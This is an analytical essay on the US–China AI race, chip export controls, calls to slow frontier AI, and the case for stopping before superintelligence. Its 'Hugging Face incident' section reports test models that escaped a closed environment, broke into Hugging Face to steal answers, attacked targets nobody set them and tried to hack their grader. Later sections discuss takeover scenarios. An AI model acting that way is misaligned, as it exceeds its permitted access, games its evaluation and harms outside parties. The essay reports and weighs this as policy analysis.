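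### How large the American lead is

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how far the best open-weight model, one that anyone can download, lags behind publicly available proprietary models. The lag is the time since a proprietary model first reached the same score. The best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It was 64 days behind when Moonshot released it on November 4 and 93 days behind by December 3.

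The gap looks larger on harder tests. In late October, Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, revised its main index to include more real software engineering, scientific research and non-public questions. Claude Fable 5.2 scores 65 on the new version and Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 47, according to *美国大模型为何再度领先？* (祁, 2026), a Chinese commentary on why American models are pulling ahead again. The same Kimi model fell from fourth in the world on the old version to twelfth on the new one. 祁 thinks older tests may have missed this gap because they were less like the long, independent work that now matters most.

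Estimates from earlier in the year were mostly longer than three months:

- Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, with a range of four to 14.
- CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind in the spring.
- In July CAISI (2026) judged another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, similar to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from the previous December.

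Moonshot's announcement of Kimi K3 on July 16 made estimates of a comfortable American lead look out of date. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) said that the lead might have collapsed. K3 beat Claude Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published and GPT-5.6 Sol on 19, according to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026). But British and American government testers found K3 far behind on offensive hacking, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. CAISI based K3's cyber score on a single benchmark with 41 tasks, which makes that result less certain.

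Chinese media prefer to give the gap as a percentage. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3 percent, the lowest on record, and Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026) cited 2.7 percent from Stanford's AI Index. A gap this small can still represent months of work. On Epoch AI's index, Fable 5 scored 163 and Kimi K3 158, a difference of about 3 percent. Epoch AI found that in 2026 open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of eight points, or four months. At that rate, the five-point gap between Fable 5 and Kimi K3 would be about two and a half months.

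The current gap between American and Chinese models is probably at least three months, and could plausibly be half a year or more for the hardest work. All these figures compare released models, and METR's tests early in 2026 suggested that American companies had considerably better unreleased ones. Chinese companies may also have unreleased models, but they have far fewer chips to run them on. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, writes that the gap could grow to as much as nine months because of export controls, China's immature chip technology and a crackdown on distillation.

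### China's access to chips

The American lead in chips is much larger than its lead in models. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, will produce 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. China still can't make high-bandwidth memory at scale or get the most advanced lithography machines, and executives at its top labs say a shortage of compute is a main limit on progress.

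Chinese developers can use more computing power than Huawei supplies because they also train on American chips. US prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly train their best models in data centres in Southeast Asia. American law does not prevent this because it covers the sale of chips, not remote access to them. One study cited by Anthropic estimates that the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if it closed such routes.

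### Whether the leader would stay ahead

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that a small lead would be decisive. Very advanced AI might let a country dominate a rival that had only today's models, but perhaps not a rival whose models were only slightly behind. Military strength also depends on large numbers of weapons, and AI can't quickly build the factories to make them while robotics lags. The leader would also have to overcome China's nuclear deterrent.

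A rival can also catch up by stealing the model. Experts generally put AI companies at level two or three on a common five-level security scale, where only the top level would stop a determined state. Reaching the next levels would take much longer than a few months.

Recursive self-improvement is the best reason to think a small lead could become a large one. When progress doubles in speed, as METR found it roughly had at Anthropic, a three-month lead amounts to six months of progress at the old pace. A company with more chips can also run more automated researchers, which would widen the gap further. 祁 suspects this is already part of why American models are pulling ahead.

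Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that such rapid progress would make it easier to lose control of the AI, and then no country would have the advantage. That is a serious problem for anyone who wants to race, but the lead could still be decisive if the leading country kept control of its AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also doubted that anyone could pull far ahead, partly because extra compute and data seemed to bring diminishing returns when they wrote. That reason looks weaker after the acceleration of the past year.

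Anthropic's version of the argument doesn't require permanent dominance, because even a temporary lead in hacking or weapons design is worth having. But if the leader can't make its advantage permanent, falling behind for a while is also less disastrous. This version is therefore more believable, but it justifies taking fewer risks for speed.

### Sabotage and war

A government that expects its rival to gain a decisive advantage has a strong reason to use force to prevent this. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect sabotage, cyberattacks and possibly missile strikes on data centres. AI could also make nuclear war more likely. If it helped one side find the other's submarines and missiles, or disable its command systems, both sides would be more tempted to fire at the first sign of an attack.

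Some strategists want to use this threat to prevent a race. In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a deterrence system called mutual assured AI malfunction, in which each country would sabotage any rival project heading for superintelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think it might buy time, but they don't know whether it is wise. If data centres became hard to hack, missiles might be the only threat left, and a government could fire them because it misjudged what a rival was training. Better algorithms would also reduce the need for large data centres, eventually leaving fewer obvious targets.

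The risk of attack is a good reason to fear a race, but slowing down would not remove that risk. China would have much the same motive to sabotage a careful American project that was two years ahead. The lead Anthropic wants could therefore be dangerous even without a frantic race. A slower pace would help mainly by giving the two governments time to make credible promises to each other.

### Whether China would hold back

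Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum revise the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma as their argument proceeds. The table gives the value of each outcome to one of the two countries.

| Outcome | Case for racing | After adding the dangers of a race | After doubting a decisive advantage | After adding the gains from cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Only this country races | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
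| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Only the rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The dangers of a race don't change a country's best choice by themselves, because racing still leads to a better outcome whatever the rival does. Doubts about a decisive advantage don't change it much either. A country no longer gains by racing alone, but racing still protects it in case its rival races. A country has a positive reason to hold back only in the last column, and only if its rival does too. Taken literally, the numbers in that column favour holding back if there is more than a one-in-three chance that the rival will do the same, but they are meant only as a ranking.

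Their conclusion that racing is in nobody's interest therefore depends heavily on cooperation being feasible. They point out that the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated during the Cold War, and they would support an agreement with inspections and penalties, but they don't estimate how likely one is. However, they acknowledge that if a race could end in human extinction, it might be worse than a rival's victory, and racing might then be a mistake even against a country certain to race.

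They also deny that China was racing when they wrote in 2025. Governments were investing fairly little in frontier AI, researchers still moved between countries, and many developers gave their models away. American talk of a race could therefore persuade China to start one. The evidence since then is mixed. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026, which a company secretly racing for dominance would be unlikely to do. But Anthropic says that Chinese labs have started to keep their best models to themselves, and that Beijing has put tens of billions of dollars into AI and chips. Even Johnson, who opposes any moratorium, said that Trump and Xi needed to "make commitments to one another".

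### Whether an American slowdown would slow China too

China might not keep up its current pace if American companies slowed down, because some of its progress comes from the United States. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (2026), tilmanr and Schaeffer argue that today's gap matters less than how large the gap would be after an American slowdown. They distinguish China's own compute, talent and data from what it gets from the United States, including smuggled chips, distillation, espionage and the use of American models in research.

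If American companies slowed down, how quickly China caught up would depend on how much its developers rely on copying American work. Suppose both countries are advancing at the same speed, China is three months behind, and American companies then halve their pace. If Chinese developers keep their old speed, they catch up in six months. If they slow by a quarter because they have less to copy, they catch up in a year, and if they slow by half, they never catch up.

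There is some evidence of large-scale copying. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October 2026 think tank report, collects Anthropic's allegations that four Chinese companies used about 49,000 fraudulent accounts for at least 44.8 million exchanges with Claude. One of them, MiniMax, reportedly moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within a day of the model's release. The Decoder suggests that distillation might also explain Kimi K3's poor results on hacking.

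But the allegations come from a competitor, and they don't show how much the copying helped. Anthropic attributed more than 28 million exchanges to Alibaba and only about 150,000 to DeepSeek, whose V4 was the best Chinese model CAISI had tested by that spring. DeepSeek may have copied other models or escaped detection, but it may also have needed little help. SCSP acknowledges that benchmark scores can't separate the effects of copying from those of China's own engineering.

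Timing is a bigger problem for the claim that an American slowdown would also slow China. Chinese developers can keep learning from American models until they have nearly caught up, so running out of material to copy would slow them most when the American lead was almost gone. They would also keep the chips they already have. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that American developers now build products on Chinese open models, so China has original work that others want.

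The effect on the American lead also depends on whether companies slow training or releases. If they slowed training but kept selling every finished model, Chinese developers could continue distilling those models. Delaying releases would leave Chinese developers less to copy, even if American research continued at full speed. That would protect the lead better, but it would do little about the risks that arise inside the companies.

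### Beijing's answer

When Amodei called for pacing, he also asked Washington to stop selling powerful AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called his essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that fear-mongering and confrontation would hamper global AI governance.

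Trump called the push for a slowdown a conspiracy that helps China (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China*). Amodei wanted both pacing and chip controls so that American companies could slow down without losing their position. The United States objected to the pacing, which on its own could reduce its lead, and China objected to the chip controls, which on their own would slow its progress. European governments also said that halting AI was not an option.

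Chinese experts attributed the proposal mainly to self-interest. Xiang Ligang, who comments on technology policy, objected that Amodei wanted China's cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University noted that Anthropic competes with Chinese open models. The telecom analyst Ma Jihua told the state-run Global Times that American firms had become nervous about China's progress, and predicted that "No company will actually slow down" (Qi, 2026, *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*). Other experts in that article saw the calls for a slowdown and Johnson's refusal of a moratorium as two ways of protecting American dominance.

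Ma's prediction is too cynical, since OpenAI had already paused some of its reinforcement learning that summer. But his suspicion has some basis, because much of the computing power OpenAI later took from its Astra-class models went to other models. Xiang's objection is harder to answer. Anthropic believes that China will negotiate more productively when it is far behind, but Beijing could just as well decide to catch up before negotiating.

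## The case for slowing down so that safety work can catch up

Supporters of slowing down accept much of the case for speed. Amodei begins his September essay with the diseases that AI could cure, and mentions that his father died of one that became curable a few years later. He also worries about China. But he believes companies are now improving their models faster than they can learn to control them, and he wants the companies to slow down enough for safety work to catch up.

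The argument is mainly that safety researchers need time to prepare for each new level of capability. If AI progress doubles in speed, they have half as long. Ethan Perez, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, wrote in a comment on *Pacing the Frontier* that safety teams already "have to sprint" to prevent new risks every few months, and that they will eventually hit problems that take longer. One such problem, described by Xerxes Dotiwalla of Google, is that researchers can test whether an AI behaves well but can't yet test whether it will keep behaving well when it matters.

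AI could speed up safety research as well as capabilities research, so the two might advance at the same pace. OpenAI hopes to build automated safety researchers for this reason, but it says that it can't assume safety work will keep pace and that more capable systems can be harder to monitor.

### The employees' statement of July 2026

The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier*, published on July 28, 2026, wanted the government to help develop the tools for a slowdown, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They argued that competition prevents any one company or country from slowing down by itself, and that nobody yet has the means to slow everyone at once. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said that "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

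The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* lists among the signatories Amodei and four other Anthropic co-founders, the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta AI and Thinking Machines, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the statement as companies. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, quotes a rough estimate, based on LinkedIn staff numbers, that about one in ten Anthropic employees signed, compared with one in 30 at OpenAI and one in 50 at Google DeepMind. Almost half of the signatures came from Anthropic. Musk's SpaceXAI was notably absent.

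In their comments, the signatories disagree about how urgent a slowdown is. David Clyde, who trains models at OpenAI, is afraid of every path he can see that doesn't include a negotiated slowdown soon. His colleague Micah Carroll thinks the world may soon want an indefinite ban on AI development. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic doesn't think the current pace is dangerous yet. Danny Sawyer of Google fears that pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because he would prefer a carefully planned attempt to a sudden reaction to a crisis.

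They also disagree about who should be in charge. John Schulman of Thinking Machines wants companies to start designing the tools before the government gets involved, while Francesca Surraco of Anthropic wants binding regulation now. Luke Drago, also of Thinking Machines, warns that many proposals for a slowdown would concentrate control of AI. Brandon Houghton of OpenAI worries that rules covering only public models would push the most advanced work into private systems that outsiders can't examine. METR found that companies were already using much better models than they sold, which strongly supports Houghton's point.

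Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of superintelligence, thinks the statement is too soft. Its opening line says that a dramatically better future "is not guaranteed". Soares replies that experts are arguing over whether the chance of AI destroying civilisation is 2 to 20 percent or above 90 percent. If engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, he says, the authorities would close it immediately. Mowshowitz agrees that the wording understates the danger but thinks the organisers were right to keep it vague, because that let people with very different fears sign. The vagueness was probably good tactics, but it also means that nobody can fairly count the 1,171 signatures as votes for slowing down now.

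### Why Amodei changed his mind

Amodei went further in September and asked for slower progress immediately. He still thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when the Future of Life Institute called for one, because researchers would have had little to do with the extra time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently on their own and were not capable of serious deception or hacking. He compares studying them for alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do misbehave in ways that matter, so researchers can learn from them. He believes that even one or two extra years before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if companies used the time for alignment.

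In terms of Bostrom's "swift to harbor, slow to berth", Amodei thinks the slow part should begin now.

Amodei had come to this view only recently. In January 2026 he published *The Adolescence of Technology*, a 20,000-word essay on the dangers of AI. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, recommended it more for its remedies than its warnings. In the essay, Amodei called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable", arguing that authoritarian countries would keep going.

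Amodei has not dropped that objection. Berkowitz quotes him as saying that democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies lead, because Chinese projects will pull ahead if they slow down any more. That lead is probably only a matter of months, and Amodei wants a year or two. The rest of that time would have to come from a bigger lead, an agreement with China, or Chinese developers slowing down because they had less to copy.

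He changed his mind about the danger because of the Hugging Face incident and because AI had started to speed up AI research, which he says has made progress drastically faster since about the summer.

### Evidence that AI is speeding up AI research

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published figures from their own research teams. In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that its model Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code added to the company's codebase in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. In November, OpenAI published *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, which measures how often agents complete research tasks without help. The table gives the companies' main measurements of change over time.

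| Measurement | Earlier | Later | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code added per Anthropic engineer per day | 2024 level | 8 times as much (spring 2026) | Counts lines of code, not their value |
| Claude's success on open-ended coding tasks at Anthropic | 26% (late 2025) | 76% (May 2026) | Another copy of Claude judged success |
| Speed-up Claude achieves in code that trains a small model | 3 times (May 2025) | 52 times (April 2026) | Depends on how slow the original code was |
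| Claude suggests a better next research step than the human took | 51% (November 2025) | 64% (April 2026) | Covers only cases where the human took a detour |
| OpenAI agents complete a 2–4 hour research task unaided | 23% (March 2026) | 46% (October 2026) | Success varies widely by type of task |

Anthropic says the eightfold rise in code almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent thought they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI, and the company believes the true figure was somewhat lower. The 52-fold speed-up is more impressive, because a skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the same code four times as fast, but someone had already chosen the goal and decided how to measure success.

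AI is still weakest at choosing what to work on. Anthropic's figure of 64 percent comes from 129 moments when a researcher had gone off course, so the human was easy to beat. When Anthropic ran the same test on 127 moments when the researcher had made a strong choice, the models' suggestions were better only about 20 percent of the time. OpenAI's figures also vary a lot with the type of work. Its agents succeeded in 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed in 75 percent of those that involved writing code to run finished models (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*).

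In April, Anthropic gave a team of Claude agents an open problem in safety research, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the performance gap closed between the weak supervisor and a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23 percent of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing power. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models. Still, the result is some evidence that AI can speed up safety work as well as capabilities, at least where researchers can score the results automatically.

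None of these figures measures how much faster the models are improving, which is what matters most for Amodei's argument. METR's estimate of a twofold speed-up at Anthropic, published two months after his essay, comes closer. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) says the estimate is based on Anthropic's combined index of benchmarks, where scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other companies' models, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's older scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

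METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. But METR thought that other causes had probably contributed more than AI to the acceleration in late 2025. The evidence therefore supports Amodei's claim that AI is speeding up its own development, but it is harder to confirm that progress has been "drastically faster" since the summer.

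Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the companies' internal data differ greatly from the forecasts of imminent superintelligence. He finds that benchmark trends gave predictions 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google when predicting the length of task that AI completes with 80 percent success in real research. He also finds OpenAI's real figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. This is a good reason to distrust forecasts that rely on benchmarks, and METR's estimate relies on them too. But OpenAI's researchers have been giving agents harder work as the agents improve, which could hide some of the progress.

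*Lossy self-improvement* (Lambert, 2026) also accepts that AI is helping to improve AI, but doubts that this will lead to a sudden takeoff. Anthropic describes one reason it might not, known in computing as Amdahl's law. When part of a process speeds up, the parts that haven't sped up limit the overall speed. If AI did 80 percent of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would go only five times as fast. Anthropic has already found that people can't review code as quickly as Claude writes it.

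People can favor pacing without expecting a sudden takeoff, though. A steady doubling of the pace of AI progress would halve the time available for safety work, and a fivefold speed-up would cut it to a fifth. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

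### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had just released, and a more capable research model that it never planned to release. The test environment was meant to be closed, but the models got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to steal the answers to the test. Nolan reports that Hugging Face detected the break-in, contained it and told law enforcement days before OpenAI connected the break-in to its test.

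OpenAI said the evidence suggested that the agents were extremely focused on solving the test. They were not trying to harm anyone, but Amodei still finds their behaviour alarming. The agents worked as a swarm, attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, sacrificed themselves for the success of the group, and tried to hack the system that was grading them.

Since this was a hacking test, the models had some reason to attack something, and the research model refused fewer requests than a normal product would. The incident is therefore weak evidence of how often models would launch such attacks in ordinary work. It is much stronger evidence about OpenAI's safeguards, because the company had lost control of its own test and did not realise it for days. Delaying public releases would not have prevented the attack, which happened during internal research.

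OpenAI shut down the research model, encrypted it and restricted access. Several outside safety experts thought the incident might have reached the "critical" level in OpenAI's safety policy, at which the company has promised to pause development until it has better controls. By late July OpenAI had not confirmed that the incident reached that level.

Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but Amodei thinks that in six to 12 months a similar swarm with better skills might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That forecast assumes that hacking ability keeps improving quickly while alignment and containment do not. The second assumption is uncertain, since OpenAI has tightened its research environments and now requires more evidence of good behaviour during training. Even so,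 the incident is a reason to fix such problems before models get much better at hacking.

The incident at OpenAI might seem to call for better security there rather than slower progress everywhere. Amodei replies that similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic, and that every frontier company should act as if this one had happened to it. This is a convincing argument for stricter safeguards, but it supports a general slowdown only if companies can't build them at the current pace.

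### Who joined him

Some people at the companies had already gone further than the July statement. Days before Amodei's essay, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a voluntary slowdown, Fortune reported. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had signed the July statement, resigned with a warning about the threat to humanity.

Musk replied to Amodei's essay within about an hour, writing that "Dario is right". This surprised people because he had stayed out of the industry's earlier joint calls for a slowdown. An hour and a half later, Altman agreed "that we need to pace the frontier". Hassabis replied more cautiously that evening, calling the direction correct but saying that "the details need working through".

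Altman also said that OpenAI would have independent evaluators working inside the company, an idea he called "great," according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). This is the first step in Amodei's plan, followed by agreements among democracies and then with China, and Anthropic committed to it immediately. But admitting evaluators doesn't slow development by itself. The company heads had agreed on a direction and on a way to check each other's safety practices, but not on how fast to develop AI.

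### Self-interest and hype

Many critics think that the companies are promoting themselves. Fortune (2026) noted that Anthropic was valued at almost $1 trillion and preparing to go public when it published its June figures. In *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement*, invertedpassion (2026) points out that a company about to sell shares benefits from looking as though its progress is accelerating. Amodei's essay also gives some support to Sacks's suspicion about newer competitors. In it, Amodei promises that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice the leading developers' commercial advantage, which might worry smaller companies trying to catch up.

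The evidence doesn't depend entirely on the companies' honesty. METR took no payment from Anthropic, apart from free use of its models, and Hugging Face discovered the break-in itself. OpenAI also published its agents' 75 percent failure rate on an important type of work, which it would be unlikely to do just for marketing. Altman said in September that OpenAI would not go public this year because it had too much safety work to do, which is a costly decision if he means it. But Anthropic's redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement, although the company's stated reason, to avoid helping other developers, is plausible.

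Even invertedpassion, who warns readers about Anthropic's motives, concludes that a crude form of recursive improvement has already started. The commercial motive is a good reason to check the size of the claimed speed-up, but not to assume that there isn't one, because a company can profit from a true warning.

Lambert thinks the fear is sincere but exaggerated. In *Where I stand on RSI*, published a week after Amodei's essay, he argues that the competitive culture of San Francisco's AI companies amplifies every concern. He says people there were already anxious about AI, and watching thousands of agents do useful work increases their anxiety. He recalls that safety advocates warned in 2023 and 2024 of dangers that did not arrive when predicted, and that those warnings cast doubt on the future of openly shared AI models. He says the step from incidents like the one involving Hugging Face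 to human extinction "feels very religious".

He is right that the incident was far from extinction. But this criticism applies less to Amodei's case for pacing than to the July signatories' more dramatic comments, because the disaster Amodei describes in detail is a very expensive cyberattack. Amodei also agrees with Lambert that the alarm of 2023 came too early. Premature warnings should make people more sceptical of exact dates, but they are a weaker reason to doubt a danger that has already appeared in a milder form.

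### Can the companies do it?

The most practical objection is that companies won't be able to slow down even if they want to. ABC News lists competition at home and abroad, the pursuit of profit and opposition from President Trump among the obstacles. Geoff Penington, an OpenAI employee who signed the July statement, expects antitrust problems because competition law can bar rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. Amodei acknowledges that some forms of coordination are legally difficult and will need government support.

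Anthropic had already explained in June why an international agreement would be hard. Developers can hide a training run far more easily than a government can hide a missile silo, and anyone who secretly continued while others paused could take the lead. Countries have built inspection systems for other dangerous technologies, but doing so took decades. Anthropic said it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers did too and everyone could verify it. That condition protects Anthropic from being overtaken, but it also means the promise has no effect until someone finds a way to verify that developers have slowed down or paused.

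Amodei argues that a modest slowdown is easier to accept than a halt. He writes that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up fairly little strategic advantage and could make AI much safer. This is plausible if the dangerous part of the acceleration is what AI itself has recently added. By METR's central estimate, halving Anthropic's pace would only return it to its speed in 2024 and most of 2025, which few people considered slow at the time.

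Altman said that OpenAI did not need to wait for new laws or an antitrust exemption before working on safety. That is true of the evaluators and of any slowdown a company is willing to make alone. It does not help with a limit on everyone's speed, which the July signatories thought the world still lacked the tools to set.

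## The case for stopping before superintelligence

Amodei wants AI to keep improving, but no faster than safety work allows. People who want to stop think that today's methods can't make a superintelligence safe, however slowly developers proceed. They also think that nobody could undo a failure or tell in advance which training run will produce a system too dangerous to control. If they are right, developers have to stop well short of superintelligence and wait for better methods.

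Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Nate Soares, its president, made the best-known case for stopping in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. But in *Why don't you care about the values of any entities*, a page on the book's website, they call themselves "ardent fans of most technology" and say that humanity should build superintelligence someday.

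### Why Yudkowsky and Soares expect everyone to die

Their argument starts from how companies make AI models. Engineers run a training process that adjusts hundreds of billions of numbers until the model performs well, rather than writing its behaviour line by line. Nobody can look at the finished numbers and work out how the model will act. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) quotes the book's phrase for this, "grown, not crafted".

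Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training a model to succeed also trains it to act as if it wants things. A chess engine, for example, has no feelings about its queen but protects it because doing so wins games. Companies strengthen this tendency when they build agents that pursue goals on their own.

The goals an AI acquires in training may not be the ones its developers intended. Evolution favoured humans who survived and reproduced, yet humans ended up craving ice cream. A model that learned to be helpful and honest in training could likewise end up pursuing strange goals once it has more power and options.

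Such a system would not have to hate people to kill them. Soares told the podcast Clearer Thinking that if AI systems don't care about people and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect". It would not need people as trading partners either. *But why would the AI kill us?* compares people to horses, which lost their economic use and are still around only because some humans like them. An AI that could rearrange a person's atoms into a better trading partner would spare the person only if it liked having people around.

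Yudkowsky and Soares are confident that humanity would lose to a superintelligence, because it could think far faster than people, copy itself in minutes and invent weapons nobody has thought of. They also think developers would get only one attempt at making it safe. Adler's review, which shares the title of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares this to sending a spacecraft to Mars, since engineers can only approximate the conditions there until it enters the atmosphere. Similarly, alignment researchers can safely experiment only on systems too weak to kill everyone, so the first time they tried their methods on a stronger system, failure would be fatal.

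Amodei wants more time with current models because they misbehave in ways that researchers can study. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the lessons from that research to fail on the first superintelligent system, and this is their main disagreement with him.

### Does unaligned mean lethal?

The Hugging Face incident supports part of this argument, because it shows that training for success can produce ruthless methods. It is much weaker evidence that training produces alien goals, because OpenAI's agents were still pursuing the task their developers had set.

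The book relies heavily on the comparison with evolution. Kraus objects that no engineer supervised evolution, paused it to check the results or invented clever tests. The comparison makes it plausible that a model's goals will differ from the intended ones, but it doesn't establish how much. The political website CPAML reports a related objection from the philosopher William MacAskill, who distinguishes an AI that sometimes does something other than what its developers wanted from one that tries hard to disempower humanity whenever it can. The book's argument requires the second kind, but imperfect alignment leads to the first.

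Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that imperfect concern for people isn't enough. If the horse comparison is right, the AI would have to prefer real people to anything else it could build from the same material. That condition is hard to meet for a system that pursues one aim without limit, but easier for one that also accepts rules about what it may do. Nobody knows which kind of system a superintelligence would be.

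*I enjoyed most of IABIED* criticizes the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* for switching between two claims. The first is that a superintelligence built with techniques like today's would kill everyone. The second, stated in the book's title, is that a superintelligence built with any techniques would do so. The first could be true and the second false if methods improve in time.

AI itself might improve alignment methods. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* imagines 10,000 copies of the most competent and trustworthy researchers, running at ten times human speed. Within months, they could do more alignment research than the field has done so far. They could start by aligning a system slightly more capable than themselves, rather than a superintelligence in one step. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that any AI able to solve the problem alone would already be too dangerous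 to trust, and that people can't tell which proposed solutions are right. In Anthropic's April experiment, the agents beat human researchers without being superintelligent, but they relied on an automatic score, which nobody has for the alignment of a superintelligence.

The claim that developers get only one attempt also needs more support. A commenter on *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* accepts that testing a harmless system is different from deploying a lethal one, but points out that a machine built in America usually works in Australia. The book has to show that the difference between harmless and lethal systems would make alignment methods fail. Kraus suggests that Yudkowsky and Soares may be assuming a sudden jump in ability, like the one between chimpanzees and humans. If progress is smoother, each generation of safety methods only has to handle systems slightly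 more capable than the last. METR found that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed, which leaves less time to develop each generation of methods but is not a jump of that kind.

Even a hostile superintelligence might fail to take over. Kraus lists ways to make a takeover harder, such as better security at AI companies and biology labs, and cheap models that monitor the powerful ones. Billions of other capable AI agents could also exist by then and could help stop it, though Yudkowsky and Soares expect those agents to side with each other rather than with people.

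The book illustrates a takeover with a story about an AI called Sable, which can solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, when its training ends. Its makers do no real safety testing, there is no meaningful regulation, and nobody suspects that an AI is behind the disasters that follow. Real people are less oblivious, since the heads of four AI companies have already called publicly for a slower pace. They can still be slow to notice problems, though. OpenAI took days to realise that its own test had caused the break-in at Hugging Face. *Resources for Part II* says that the story isn't a prediction, so these differences don't refute the book's argument.

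The book gives good reasons to think that building a superintelligence with present methods would be reckless. But it does not justify near-certainty that everyone would die, such as the 99.5 percent chance of being killed by AI that Yudkowsky once gave a New York Times columnist. In *More Was Possible*, Collier also complains that the book doesn't fully explain its premises.

The case for stopping doesn't require that certainty. Researchers at MIRI who have drafted a treaty argue that even a 10 percent chance of extinction is unacceptable. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38 percent of respondents from top AI conferences gave at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, though most gave less. In a discussion of *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, MacAskill says he knows nobody who puts the risk at 10 percent and also thinks that only a global moratorium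 could lower it. If the risk is 10 percent, supporters of a stop have to show that a ban would leave much less risk than pacing and better safeguards would, which they would hardly need to show if the risk were above 90 percent.

### The statement of October 2025

On October 22, 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65*, the statement sets two conditions for lifting the ban. Scientists would have to agree broadly that developers can build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and the public would have to support building it strongly.

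The ban would stay in place if scientists agreed that superintelligence was safe but the public still didn't want it. The statement doesn't specify how anyone would measure scientific agreement or public support, or how governments would enforce the ban. It also leaves companies free to build anything short of superintelligence, but doesn't explain how they would know when to stop.

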